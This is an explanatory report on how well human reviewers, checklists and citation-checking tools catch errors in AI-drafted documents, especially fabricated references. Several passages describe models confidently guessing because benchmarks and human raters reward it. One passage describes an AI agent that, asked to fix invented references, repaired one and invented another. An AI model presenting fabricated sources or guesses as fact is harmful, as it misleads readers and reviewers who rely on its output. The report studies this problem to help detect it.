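# Human review of AI-generated errors in published documents: what checking catches and what it misses

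## What reviewers check and what kinds of error AI text contains

In human review of AI-generated text, people read, correct and approve a document that a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, has written in whole or in part. Publishers, law firms and government departments rely on this review to keep errors out of what they issue, but it does not always catch them. A paper that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted in 2025 cites "EST: Event spatio-temporal transformer for object recognition with event cameras", by four named authors, on pages 1–5 of the 2023 proceedings of the signal-processing conference ICASSP. The title uses the right technical vocabulary and the conference is real, but its proceedings contain no such paper. Three to five specialists reviewed every paper that NeurIPS accepted that year, yet the reference remained in the published version. Ansari (2026)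 describes it and 99 others like it in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*. A reference to a work that does not exist is called a fabricated reference or, in many studies, a hallucinated citation.

### Why language models invent references

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers fit a model to a very large body of text so that it learns which words are likely to follow which. Spelling, grammar and the layout of a bibliography follow patterns that recur constantly in this text, and the model reproduces them almost without fault. A minor paper's author and volume number follow no pattern, may appear in the text once or never, and cannot be worked out from the rest of it. When a user requests a reference, the model still produces a likely continuation, with surnames common in the field, a title in the field's vocabulary and a journal that prints such work.

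Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) express this mathematically in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They compare writing a valid answer with the easier task of sorting candidate answers into valid and invalid ones. If a model's probabilities are well calibrated and possible wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones, the error rate in its generated text is at least about twice its error rate in sorting. Where facts follow no pattern, sorting is close to guessing, so the model will produce errors even if its training text contained none. A related result is that the rate of invention is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, the model should invent at least 20% of birthdays, but it will rarely get a national capital wrong because capitals appear many times.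 These bounds apply to a model just after pretraining, so they explain where invention comes from better than they predict how much of it remains in a finished product.

In an earlier version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots about the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each chatbot gave a different title and year, all of them wrong. None had searched the web.

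Models guess partly because of how developers score them. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns zero. If a wrong answer lost three points, guessing would raise the average score only when the model was more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Yet o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini often declines to answer and makes far fewer errors. Human ratings can also encourage guessing. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones to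 hedged ones, so a polished fabrication can be rewarded more than an admission of ignorance.

Researchers disagree about whether developers could eliminate hallucination, though the dispute is partly about definitions. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language account of the work by Kalai's group, denies that hallucination is inevitable, because a model can abstain. These claims can both be true, since a model that abstains doesn't give the true answer but doesn't state a false one either. The difference matters to reviewers because they can spot a gap in a draft far more easily than a false entry in its bibliography.

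Ansari found one of the invented references in the NeurIPS collection, to a non-existent computer-vision paper, in the first version of an earlier preprint, whose authors later corrected it. Ansari infers that a model learned the false reference from that preprint. This is plausible, but similar models might also have invented the same reference independently for two groups of authors.

Models in late 2026 still guess, at widely differing rates. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current edition, defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct, which include partial answers and refusals. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026)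 gave rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave rates of 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Newer models therefore do not always do better on this measure, although Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had brought the rate down from 92% to 51%.

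Each percentage is a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its 11% rate applies to the other 42% and comes to fewer than 5 wrong answers per 100 questions. The published scores for Claude Opus 5.5 imply about 17 per 100. The benchmark also tests recall, whereas a model that drafts a report with a search tool can look up a reference before including it. The figures show that models still guess, but they can't be used to work out how many references in a given report are false.

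### Reading a document and opening its sources

Reading-based review means judging a document by the reviewer's knowledge and sense of plausibility, without opening the sources. Evidence-checking review means comparing each claim, figure, quotation and reference with the material behind it. One person may do both, and a careful reader will often look up something that seems odd. But a reader who checks only what seems odd can miss errors in text from a language model. The model fills in missing facts with whatever is typical, so the text tends to look least odd where a fact is missing.

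Instructions to journal referees mostly describe reading. The University of Cambridge says referees assess validity, significance and originality, and whether the paper refers properly to the work of others. Emerald Publishing, in *The critical role of reviewers*, asks whether the references are mostly recent and relevant, and whether the authors cite themselves too much. The checklist in *Reviewer guidelines* from AJOL, a platform for African journals, covers relevance, currency, missing works, style and any errors. A referee can answer nearly all of this from the printed reference list. A fabricated reference tends to meet these criteria because it is usually recent, on topic and correctly formatted.

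One exception is *Roles and Responsibilities for Referees of International Peer Reviewed Journals* (2023), which lists checking the accuracy of references among the tasks a referee must make time for. Guidance on this duty is therefore uneven. The more common assumption is that peer review "depends to a large extent on trust", as Hames (2013) writes in *Ethical Guidelines for Peer Reviewers* for the Committee on Publication Ethics. A referee who works on that assumption trusts that authors have read what they cite.

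Guidelines are weak evidence of what reviewers do. One of the references that Ansari collected is better evidence. It names its author as "Firstname Lastname" and has a placeholder for a web address or identifier to be added later. A reader could see that something is wrong with it without searching a database. It was published anyway, which suggests that the paper's reviewers did not read the reference list closely, if they read it at all. But the collection contains only references that got through review, so it cannot show how many others reviewers caught.

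Other reviewers check for other things. A journal editor chooses suitable referees and weighs their reports. A newspaper editor reads for sense, fairness and legal risk. The supervising partner in a law firm reads an associate's draft for its argument and strategy, and usually assumes that the associate has read the cases. American federal courts require whoever signs a filing to have made a reasonable inquiry, but that rule does not give anyone time to look up each judgment. A government clearance officer sends a draft to the offices with an interest in it, which check for conflicts with policy, law or earlier statements. Moderators at the preprint server arXiv also screen submissions, but Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, point out that this process was never meant for systematic audits of reference lists, and most fabricated references pass it. All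 these people can hold up a document, but few are responsible for opening its sources, and each can easily assume that someone earlier in the chain has done so. Where anyone has that job, it belongs to specialists such as magazine fact-checkers.

### Kinds of error

Eight kinds of error recur in documents written with AI. Three concern references, and Ansari supplies real examples of these. The examples of the other five are made up and all concern one imaginary trial. In that trial, a drug lowered blood pressure by 4 points in 200 men, and 30 of them dropped out with dizziness.

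- A fabricated reference cites a work that does not exist, such as an article on avatars by "John Smith and Jane Doe" in a real engineering journal.
- A real reference with corrupted details points to an existing work but misdescribes it. One NeurIPS paper cites a study of machine reasoning with two authors missing, one added, and the wrong conference and year.
- A working link to the wrong work opens a genuine paper whose title and authors differ from those in the reference.
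- A false quotation puts words in someone's mouth: the draft quotes the trial's authors as calling the drug "a breakthrough", and they never wrote that.
- A wrong figure misstates a number, for instance a fall of 14 points where the trial found 4.
- An unsupported claim cites a real source that does not say what the claim says. The draft cites the trial as proof that the drug prevents strokes, which the trial did not measure.
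- An omission leaves out something the reader needs, here the 30 men who dropped out.
- Faulty reasoning draws a conclusion that does not follow, such as that the drug must work equally well in women.

Several of these errors can occur together. An invented title often comes with a working link to an unrelated paper, and a reviewer who clicks on it sees a respectable article and moves on. A claim with a fabricated reference may still be true, and a reviewer who knows the subject will then agree with it and have even less reason to check the reference.

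### Four questions for a checker

A checker can put four questions to a cited claim. They run from the cheapest to the most laborious.

| Question | What the checker has to open | Errors it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | A catalogue or database | Fabricated reference |
| Is it the work described? | The source's own title page or record | Corrupted details; working link to the wrong work |
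| Does it say this? | The passage, table or calculation behind the claim | False quotation; wrong figure; unsupported claim |
| Does the document fairly represent the evidence? | The whole source, and other work on the subject | Omission; faulty reasoning about the evidence |

Source lookup confirms that a cited work exists and that its authors, title, venue and identifier match the reference. Software can do much of this. The details must all match a single record, because an invented reference can have a working link, real authors and a plausible title. The lookup that Zhao and colleagues built searches only for titles that do not exist, so it misses a real title with the wrong authors. A lookup can also flag a correct reference as wrong, typically because the work is a news report or appeared in a journal that the databases do not index.

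Confirming that a reference is correct does not show that the source supports the claim. Ansari acknowledges that the NeurIPS collection came from an automated search for references that could not be verified, which would miss a correct reference to a work that the paper misrepresents. Someone has to find the relevant passage and read it, and when a draft cites a 300-page report without a page number, finding the passage may take longer than reading it. A claim-to-source linkage, which records the exact passage, table or calculation supporting each claim, removes the need for that search.

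Testers of AI systems have also found that a document can meet every grading criterion and still contain unsound content. In Artificial Analysis's benchmark of legal work, a panel of three judges grades each document against a list of criteria. The current version also compares each document with the source files for its task, and a document that contains a material hallucination gets no credit even if it meets all the criteria.

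Reading-based review is best at finding faulty reasoning, since the premises and the conclusion often appear on the same page. An attentive reader can object to the inference from men to women without opening the trial, provided the draft mentions that all the patients were men. If the draft leaves that out, the reader has nothing to object to. Omissions are also hard to catch in evidence-checking review, because a checker who goes through a draft claim by claim may find every claim correct. Artificial Analysis found GPT-6.2 Sol more likely than its predecessor to leave key facts out of its answers on one coding test. To notice an omission, the checker must already know the missing fact or search material that the draft does not cite, without a reference list to show when the search is complete.

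## What probability says about how many errors a review can find

An organisation that keeps finding errors in its published documents can add a reviewer, look up a sample of the references, or run a checking tool over all of them. Elementary probability gives a rough estimate of how many errors each option can find, if certain assumptions hold.

### Several reviewers

Let p be a reviewer's detection rate, the share of the errors present that the reviewer finds. A reviewer with p = 0.3 misses any given error with probability 1 − p, or 0.7. Now let k reviewers with the same p read the same document, and suppose that when one of them misses an error, the others are no more likely to miss it. Their reviews are then independent, so the probabilities multiply, and all k reviewers miss the error with probability (1 − p)^k. At least one of them finds it with probability

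1 − (1 − p)^k

If three reviewers each have a 30% chance of finding an error, independently of one another, all three miss it with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, so together they find 66% of the errors. Five reviewers find 83% and ten find 97%. Under this formula, a large enough group will find nearly all the errors even if each reviewer finds only a small share.

Suppose instead that half the errors are visible to a reader, such as slips in the argument, and half are hidden, such as correctly formatted references to papers that don't exist. Each reviewer finds a visible error with probability 0.6 and never finds a hidden one. The average detection rate is still 0.3, but three reviewers find 94% of the visible errors and none of the hidden ones, which is 47% of the total. Ten reviewers find 50%, and a thousand would find no more unless some of them could detect the hidden errors.

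Most errors fall between these extremes. Yang, Wackerly and Rosalsky (1982) modelled proofreading by assuming that a reader has the same chance of spotting every misprint. Tierney (1983), in *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading*, objected that "adn" and "hte" are far easier to spot than misprints in the title of a German journal, and that wrong cross-references to equations are harder still. If errors differ in this way, the formula with a single average p always understates how many remain, because readers remove the easy errors early and leave harder ones for each later reading.

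The estimate understates the number of remaining errors by a larger factor with every reading. If p is 0.9 for every error, four readings should leave one error in 10,000. In one of Tierney's examples, p varies from error to error but still averages 0.9. The true number remaining is then 2 times the estimate after two readings, 6 times after three and 22 times after four. Tierney warned that the distribution behind these figures may not suit averages close to 1, so the factor of 22 is best treated as an illustration.

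A reviewer with a different blind spot helps more than the formula suggests. If one of the three readers above is replaced by someone who looks up every reference but ignores the argument, the share of errors the team finds rises from 47% to 72%. The new reader finds each hidden error with probability 0.6 and never finds visible ones, so the average detection rate is still 0.3. The two remaining readers find 84% of the visible errors, and the new reader finds 60% of the hidden ones.

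Ansari's collection of fabricated references from NeurIPS can't settle which model fits peer review better, because it contains only those that got through. Reviewers who shared a blind spot would have missed all of them, but three independent reviewers, each with p = 0.3, would also let through 34% of fabricated references, and five would let through 17%.

### Spot checks

A reviewer who has no time to look up every reference may look up a few. Suppose the reviewer picks n references at random from a list of N, of which F are fabricated, and that each lookup correctly shows whether the reference is genuine. The first pick is genuine with probability (N − F)/N. If it is, the second is genuine with probability (N − F − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. The product of these n fractions is the probability that the sample contains no fabricated references, and 1 minus that product is the probability that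 it contains at least one.

At least six of the 67 references in South Africa's draft national AI policy were made up, according to News24's *Govt’s draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026). If exactly six were fabricated, a reviewer who checks 10 references at random has a 64% chance of finding at least one of them. Checking 20 raises the chance to 89%. An hour or two of lookups would probably have revealed that the list was unreliable.

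Finding all six is much harder. A random sample of 20 contains fewer than two of them on average, and all six only about once in 2,600 samples. For an even chance of catching all six, the reviewer would have to check 60 of the 67 references. A reviewer who finds one fabricated reference in a sample should check the whole list, because deleting only that one will usually leave others in the document.

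A clean sample is also weak evidence that the whole list is clean. If the list of 67 references contained seven fabricated ones, a sample of 20 would miss them all only 7% of the time, so a clean sample makes that many fabrications unlikely. But if the list contained just one, the sample would miss it 70% of the time.

In scientific papers, lists with one or two fabricated references are more common than lists with many. Zhao and colleagues examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, about 45 per paper, and found that the recent growth in unmatched references came mainly from papers where such references make up no more than a tenth of the list. If one reference in 45 is fabricated, a reviewer who checks five at random finds it with probability 5/45, or 11%. Three reviewers who each pick five at random find it with probability 1 − (8/9)^3, or 30%. If they agreed to check 15 different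 references, the probability would rise to 33%. If all three checked the first five on the list, they would do no better than one reviewer.

The chance that a random check finds a fabricated reference depends more on the share of references that are fabricated than on their number. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) checked the reference lists of 50 survey papers about language models and found seven fabricated references in one of them. That paper has 336 references, so a random check of 10 would find at least one of the seven only 19% of the time.

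These figures describe reviewers who do check. *GhostCite* (2026), an analysis of citation validity, reports a survey in which 76.7% of reviewers did not thoroughly check references. If that figure holds for reviewers generally and an editor picks three without regard to their habits, there is a 45% chance that none of the three checks thoroughly. Reviewers who do check are also unlikely to choose references at random. A reviewer who looks up only the references that seem odd may find fewer errors than random selection would, while a specialist who looks up unfamiliar titles could find more.

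### Estimating how many errors remain

When two people review the same document, the overlap between their findings can help estimate how many errors both missed. Biologists use the same idea, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of wild animal populations. They catch some animals, mark them and release them, then later make a second catch. If a tenth of the second catch carries marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the population.

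Polya's one-page note *Probabilities in Proofreading* (1976) applied this reasoning to misprints. The method is older. *Proofreading Example*, a page on the mathematics website Cut the Knot, traces it to a 1949 paper by Deming and Chandra Sekhar, whose estimate demographers use, and to Ernest Rutherford's counts of scintillations, the tiny flashes that radiation makes on a screen.

Let M be the unknown number of errors in the document. One reviewer, with detection rate p, finds A of them. The other, with detection rate q, finds B, and C errors appear on both lists. On average A will be close to Mp and B close to Mq. If the reviewers work independently, C will be close to Mpq. Multiplying A by B and dividing by C gives

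AB/C ≈ (Mp × Mq)/(Mpq) = M

The detection rates cancel, so we don't need to know them. The two reviewers have found A + B − C different errors, and subtracting that from M leaves (A − C)(B − C)/C errors that neither has found.

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The estimated total is 12 × 10/6 = 20. Together they have found 16, so about 4 remain. With numbers this small, a slight change in the overlap can change the estimate considerably. If the two lists shared 5 errors, the estimate would be 7 remaining, and if they shared 7, it would be about 2. If they share none, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate. Polya also treated the expected numbers as if they were the numbers actually found. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (2025) supplied the first rigorous theorem for this shortcut.

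Polya called independence "an essential assumption", and it fails when readers tend to miss the same kinds of error. Suppose the same document also contains 20 fabricated references that neither reader can detect. The readers still find 12 and 10 errors with 6 in common, so the formula still gives a total of 20 errors with 4 remaining, when there are actually 40 with 24 remaining.

The algebra shows why more careful reading would not help. Let h be the share of all errors that neither reader can detect, and let p and q now be the detection rates for the rest. A is then close to Mp(1 − h), B to Mq(1 − h) and C to Mpq(1 − h). The detection rates cancel, so AB/C is close to M(1 − h), the number of detectable errors. The estimate leaves out the hidden errors because they never appear on either list.

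Agreement between reviewers is therefore ambiguous. If two readers each find the same 12 errors, the formula gives an estimate of zero remaining, but that result could come from two excellent reviewers or from two mediocre ones who notice the same things. Reviewers who look for different things can make the estimate too high. If one finds 10 flaws in the argument, the other finds 10 bad references and they share a single error, the estimated total is 100, even if the document contains only the 19 errors they found. The method works best when two people check for the same kind of error in the same way. For example, two people who each looked up all the references could use it to estimate how many bad ones they had both missed.

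Software engineers have tried the method on requirements documents, which describe in ordinary language what a program must do. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (1997), Briand, El Emam and colleagues used data on eight such documents, each with a known number of defects, that professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center had inspected individually. One, for a cash machine, had 29 defects in 17 pages. The researchers formed every possible group of two or more inspectors and compared the estimate from each group's results with the known total.

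The estimates were usually too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough to use, and the version that did best with three typically missed the true total by more than 27%. With four or five inspectors, the best versions, which allow for some defects being harder to find than others, were typically off by 5% to 16%. Allowing for differences in skill between inspectors improved the estimates little, though Briand and colleagues point out that the data came from a very mature organisation, and that such differences could matter more where inspections also train junior engineers. Their result supports Tierney's objection that differences between errors matter, and suggests that Polya's two reviewers are too few for a reliable estimate.

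Some of the NASA defects were found only during later work on the software, which gave the researchers a check that did not depend on the inspectors. In an earlier test, Eick and colleagues, who first applied capture-recapture to inspections, had no document with a known number of defects, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. The inspectors thought they did, but they could hardly have known how many defects they had missed.

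*An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (1995) describes a correction, based partly on experience, that improved the estimates. In principle, such a correction could also allow for hidden errors, but only if someone had already counted them in similar documents by opening the sources. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues later reviewed the field in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. They found that most evaluations recommended a version that allows for some defects being harder to find than others, but that the method still needed to be tried in practice.

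### False alarms

Software can look up every reference in a list, which removes the sampling problem but creates another. Suppose that 0.3% of 100,000 references are fabricated, and that a tool gives the right answer for 99% of fabricated references and 99% of real ones. The 0.3% share is realistic. Zhao and colleagues estimated rates between 0.21% and 1.91% in four collections of papers in 2025, and *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) found rates usually below 1% at four computer-science conferences.

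There are 300 fabricated references, and the tool flags 297 of them. There are 99,700 real ones, and the tool wrongly flags 1% of these, or 997. These are false alarms. Of the 1,294 flags, only 297 are right, which is 23%. In general, let b be the base rate, meaning the share of references that are fabricated, let s be the share of fabricated references that the tool flags, and let f be the share of real ones that it flags. The share of flags that are right is then

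sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

When b is small, the share of flags that are correct depends far more on f than on s. If a tool caught every fabricated reference but also flagged 1% of the real ones, only 23% of its flags would be correct. For half its flags to be correct, it could flag no more than about 0.3% of the real ones.

Such a tool is still useful because it cuts the number of references a person must look up from 100,000 to 1,294 and misses only three fabricated ones. But an editor who rejected papers because of a single flag, without looking up the reference, would usually be wrong.

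Existing tools make more errors than this imaginary one. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, ran five of them on 104 references from three documents. They had checked the references by hand and found problems in 33, including wrong authors, bad identifiers and works they could not verify.

| Tool | Problem references found (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) | Share of flags that were right |
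|---|---|---|---|
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |

Nearly a third of these references had something wrong with them, a far higher share than in ordinary papers. If Hallucinator made errors at the same rates on 100,000 references, 300 of them fabricated, it would flag about 264 of the fabricated references and more than 39,000 real ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

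Hallucinator's developers got much better results. In *Is This the Real Life?*, Stringhini and Blackburn (2026) ran the tool on 50 NeurIPS papers already known to contain fabricated references. It flagged 172 of 2,649 references, and 107 of those flags (62%) were correct. It wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of the real references, compared with 39% in Badalova and Mayr's test. The developers had built it for computer-science papers, which its databases cover well, so a tool's false-alarm rate depends on the documents as well as the software. The 62% also depends on the choice of papers, because at least 4% of their references were fabricated. If only 0.3% had been fabricated and the tool's error rates were the same, only about one flag in ten would be correct.

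Veerbeek (2026), in *How we investigated ghost references in academic articles*, reports a similar proportion from a different procedure. Veerbeek's team searched several databases and then the web for the references in 136,471 articles by researchers at Dutch universities. They checked the remaining untraced references by hand, and fewer than one in ten turned out to be fabricated. The rest included works from before the internet, translated titles, "forthcoming" articles and book chapters behind paywalls. The proportion was this low even though the team examined only articles with at least two untraceable references, which should have raised it.

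False alarms can also make errors look far more common than they are. The first version of İlter's study, from January 2026, reported that 17% of the references in its 50 survey papers led nowhere. The software had extracted the references from PDF files, where missing spaces joined identifiers to the text after them, and it had mistaken fragments of tables for references. İlter then checked the papers' source files and found that none of the 939 flagged items was a fabricated reference. Of the 9,012 references, 13 (0.14%) were fabricated. The first version had missed all 13, partly because it had extracted no references from the papers that contained nine of them.

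A second test can remove most false alarms. The first 99% tool raises the base rate from 0.3% among all references to 23% among those it flags. A second tool of the same quality, working independently, would keep 294 of the 297 correct flags and only about 10 of the 997 false ones, so 97% of the remaining flags would be right. An audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers used a series of filters this way, and 91% of its final flags were correct, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, a report from a University of Minnesota news service.

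Here too the gain depends on independence. Two tools that search the same databases tend to make the same errors, much like two readers with the same blind spot. If half of the false alarms are for real works missing from both tools' databases, both tools will flag those works, and 37% of the flags that remain after the second test will be correct, instead of 97%.

### Where real review departs from the formulas

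Reviewers of the same document are rarely independent. An editor tends to choose them from one field, they follow the same instructions, and they see the same polished text with the same gaps. The formula for several reviewers therefore usually overestimates how many errors a team will find.

It also assumes that p stays the same when more people join. But p may fall if each reviewer relies on the others to catch errors. One reviewer with a detection rate of 0.3 finds 30% of the errors, while three reviewers whose rates have each fallen to 0.1 together find only 27%.

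Capture-recapture assumes that the errors do not change between reviews. That assumption fails if the authors ask a language model to fix errors between reviews. In early 2026 Stringhini and Blackburn asked two AI agents to write survey papers and then to correct any references that did not exist. Claude Opus 4.5 had invented three of its 53 references and repaired all but one. OpenAI's Codex 5.3 had invented six of its 50 and still had six after the correction, because it repaired one and invented another, which a review of the first version could not have found.

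The largest gap is that p has to be estimated. In 1972 the software engineer Harlan Mills suggested planting artificial defects in a program and counting how many the testers found. If a reviewer finds 8 of 10 planted errors and also 12 real ones, p appears to be 0.8, so there should be about 15 real errors, with 3 still to find. But according to Briand and colleagues, Musa and colleagues argued that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones. If the reviewer's detection rate for real errors were only 0.4, the document would contain 30 real errors, with 18 still to find.

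## Experiments that plant errors in documents for experts to find

Medical journals have tried Mills's idea on their own referees in planted-error studies. Because the researchers know how many errors they inserted, they can measure a detection rate, which they can't do with ordinary published papers. The main studies predate language models, and their experts worked mostly by reading.

### The BMJ trial

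The fullest results come from the BMJ, a general medical journal. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) tested whether training improves the journal's reviewers. Of the 1,256 reviewers they assessed, 609 agreed to take part, though a later paper on the same trial reports 607. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a one-day workshop, a self-taught package sent by post, or no training. Both kinds of training covered what BMJ editors want from a review and how to appraise a randomised controlled trial, which allocates people to treatments by chance.

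Every reviewer was due to receive the same three papers, one before the training, one two to three months after it, and the last about six months later. All three were published reports of randomised trials on ways of organising clinical work, which any medical reviewer could follow. The researchers removed the authors' names, changed the titles and inserted nine major and five minor methodological errors into each paper. Reviewers had three weeks and the journal's usual guidance, were not paid, and knew that the papers were part of a study. They spent an average of just under two hours on each paper, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a pooled analysis of such trials.

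*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper (29%), 2.71 in the second (30%) and 3.0 in the third (33%). The later averages may slightly overstate how well reviewers do, because those who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer major errors in it than those who continued (2.11 against 2.67).

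Reviewers found some errors much more easily than others. In all three papers, they most often noticed biased randomisation, a flawed way of deciding who gets which treatment. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection reported it, but fewer than 40% of the rest did. Schroter and colleagues warn editors not to count on reviewers to detect most major errors, particularly those concerning the study's context. Context is harder to judge from the paper alone than biased randomisation, which readers can see on the page and which critical appraisal courses teach people to look for.

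Reviewers also differed in how many errors they found. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on peer review and predatory publishers, reports that between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper, and that the number of errors each reviewer found in the first paper had a standard deviation of 1.9. If all the reviewers had been equally good, and finding one error had made them no more likely to find another, the standard deviation would have been at most 1.4. Either some reviewers were much more skilled than others, or some searched for much longer.

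### Errors that reviewers saw and did not report

A reviewer who leaves an error out of a report may still have noticed it. Richard Smith, a former editor of the BMJ, has described another of the journal's experiments, in which none of the reviewers spotted more than five of eight planted errors. One of those reviewers was Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, who gave her account in a pair of letters from Greenhalgh and Wells to *Times Higher Education*. She didn't know the paper was part of an experiment. She told the journal that it had fatal flaws and would probably never be publishable, listed three of them, and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller list, but they never asked for one. She suspects that many other reviewers did the same. She also objects that the BMJ treated peer review as a technical search for errors, when she sees it as a matter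 of interpretation and judgement.

Schroter and colleagues accept that some of their reviewers may have stopped once they had found enough to condemn a paper, but this can't explain all the missed errors. Reviewers who did not recommend rejection had no such reason to stop, yet they found fewer errors than those who recommended it. On the second paper, 24% of untrained reviewers recommended something other than rejection, although Schroter and colleagues considered all three papers poor enough to reject.

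How much this matters depends on what the review is for. A journal reviewer can stop after finding three fatal flaws, because those are enough for an editor to reject the paper. Someone clearing a government report for publication needs to keep looking, because any error they don't mention will probably stay in the report. A reviewer whose document has two false references among 60 sound ones also has no obvious point at which to stop, since nothing in it looks fatal.

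The share of errors reviewers catch also depends partly on whether they welcome a paper's conclusion. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), describes an experiment by Emerson and colleagues with 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals. The researchers prepared two versions of a trial report that differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. Reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version and rated the methods higher in the positive version, although the methods were the same.

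### Training, reminders and checklists

In the BMJ trial, the three groups of reviewers performed about equally well on the first paper. The table shows the average number of major errors, out of nine, that each group found in the later papers.

| Group | Second paper | Third paper |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| Self-taught package | 3.14 | 3.37 |

Soon after training, both trained groups found almost one more major error than the untrained group. By the third paper the gap had narrowed, and it was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for the reviewers' earlier scores and the number of comparisons. The untrained reviewers' scores had risen, perhaps through practice or because the third paper was easier, while the trained reviewers' scores had not fallen. Even at the best score in the table, reviewers missed 63% of the major errors.

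The training made reviewers stricter. On the second paper, 92% of the self-taught group and 84% of the workshop group recommended rejection, compared with 76% of the untrained group. About four in five of the reviewers who answered expected the training to improve their reviews. Editors rated the self-taught group's reviews 0.29 points higher than the untrained group's on a five-point scale, less than the 0.4-point difference that the researchers had decided in advance would matter to an editor.

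Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a systematic review of ten randomised trials, reports that trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained ones 2.7. These figures come from a single trial with 418 reviewers, which appears to be the BMJ trial at its third paper and so not a second confirmation. Cochrane describes the difference of about half an error as a slight improvement, with low certainty, while Schroter and colleagues saw no clear benefit by the third paper.

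*Reminding Peer Reviewers of the Most Important Reporting Guideline Items*, by Speich, Mann and colleagues, describes two randomised trials in which journals emailed reviewers a list of ten items that authors often report badly and asked them to check that the manuscript covered each one. Neither the reviewers nor the authors knew the purpose of the study. In published plans for clinical trials, authors had adequately reported 46.1% of the items when reviewers got the email and 45.6% when they did not. In published trial results, the figures were 67.4% and 65.9%. Neither difference was distinguishable from zero.

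A more demanding checklist did better. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (2019), Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues recruited 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed a randomised trial. Each took an online course and then assessed one manuscript with COBPeer, an online tool that breaks the reporting rules for trials into small yes-or-no questions. The manuscripts were real, had no planted errors, and were later published by 24 medical journals. Two experienced specialists assessed each manuscript and judged which of nine items were inadequate. The researchers then compared the juniors' answers with the reports from the journals' own reviewers, who averaged 2.5 per manuscript.

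On average, the juniors classified 6.39 of the nine items correctly, compared with 5.03 for the journals' reviewers. Eight of the items concerned missing information, such as how the researchers had concealed who would get which treatment. The juniors noticed 86% of the incomplete items, while the journals' reviewers noticed 20%. The juniors also wrongly flagged 39% of the complete items, compared with 23% for the journals' reviewers.

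Across all nine items, 59% of the juniors' flags were correct, compared with 38% of the flags from the journals' reviewers. Since 39% of the items were inadequate, flagging items at random would have been right about as often as the reviewers were. The comparison is harsh on the reviewers, because nobody had asked them to check these items and they had the rest of the paper to think about. Some of their comments may also have concerned details that the specialists did not think important. But the comparison shows that a journal can't assume its reviewers have checked something just because a competent reader could have.

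The juniors' success varied with the question. When they checked whether a trial was registered, they caught 89% of the faulty reports and passed 95% of the sound ones. When they checked whether side effects were reported properly, they flagged almost every report, so they caught 97% of the faulty ones but passed only 8% of the sound ones.

To judge the ninth item, the juniors had to look outside the manuscript. They checked the public register where researchers record their plans to see whether the paper's main outcome was the one originally chosen. The main outcome had been switched in 36 of the 119 manuscripts. The juniors found 22 of these switches and the journals' reviewers found 4. The juniors also reported 19 switches that had not happened, compared with 2 for the journals' reviewers.

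The tool may have worked when the emails did not because reviewers can ignore an email, but COBPeer requires them to answer every question. The two studies also measured different things. COBPeer's developers counted what reviewers noticed, while Speich and colleagues looked at the published article, which improves only if the author acts on the reviewer's comment. The COBPeer study did not assign reviewers at random. Its junior reviewers had training, a tool, a single task and the knowledge that researchers would score them, so we can't tell from the result which of these made the difference.

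### Physicians and AI-drafted messages

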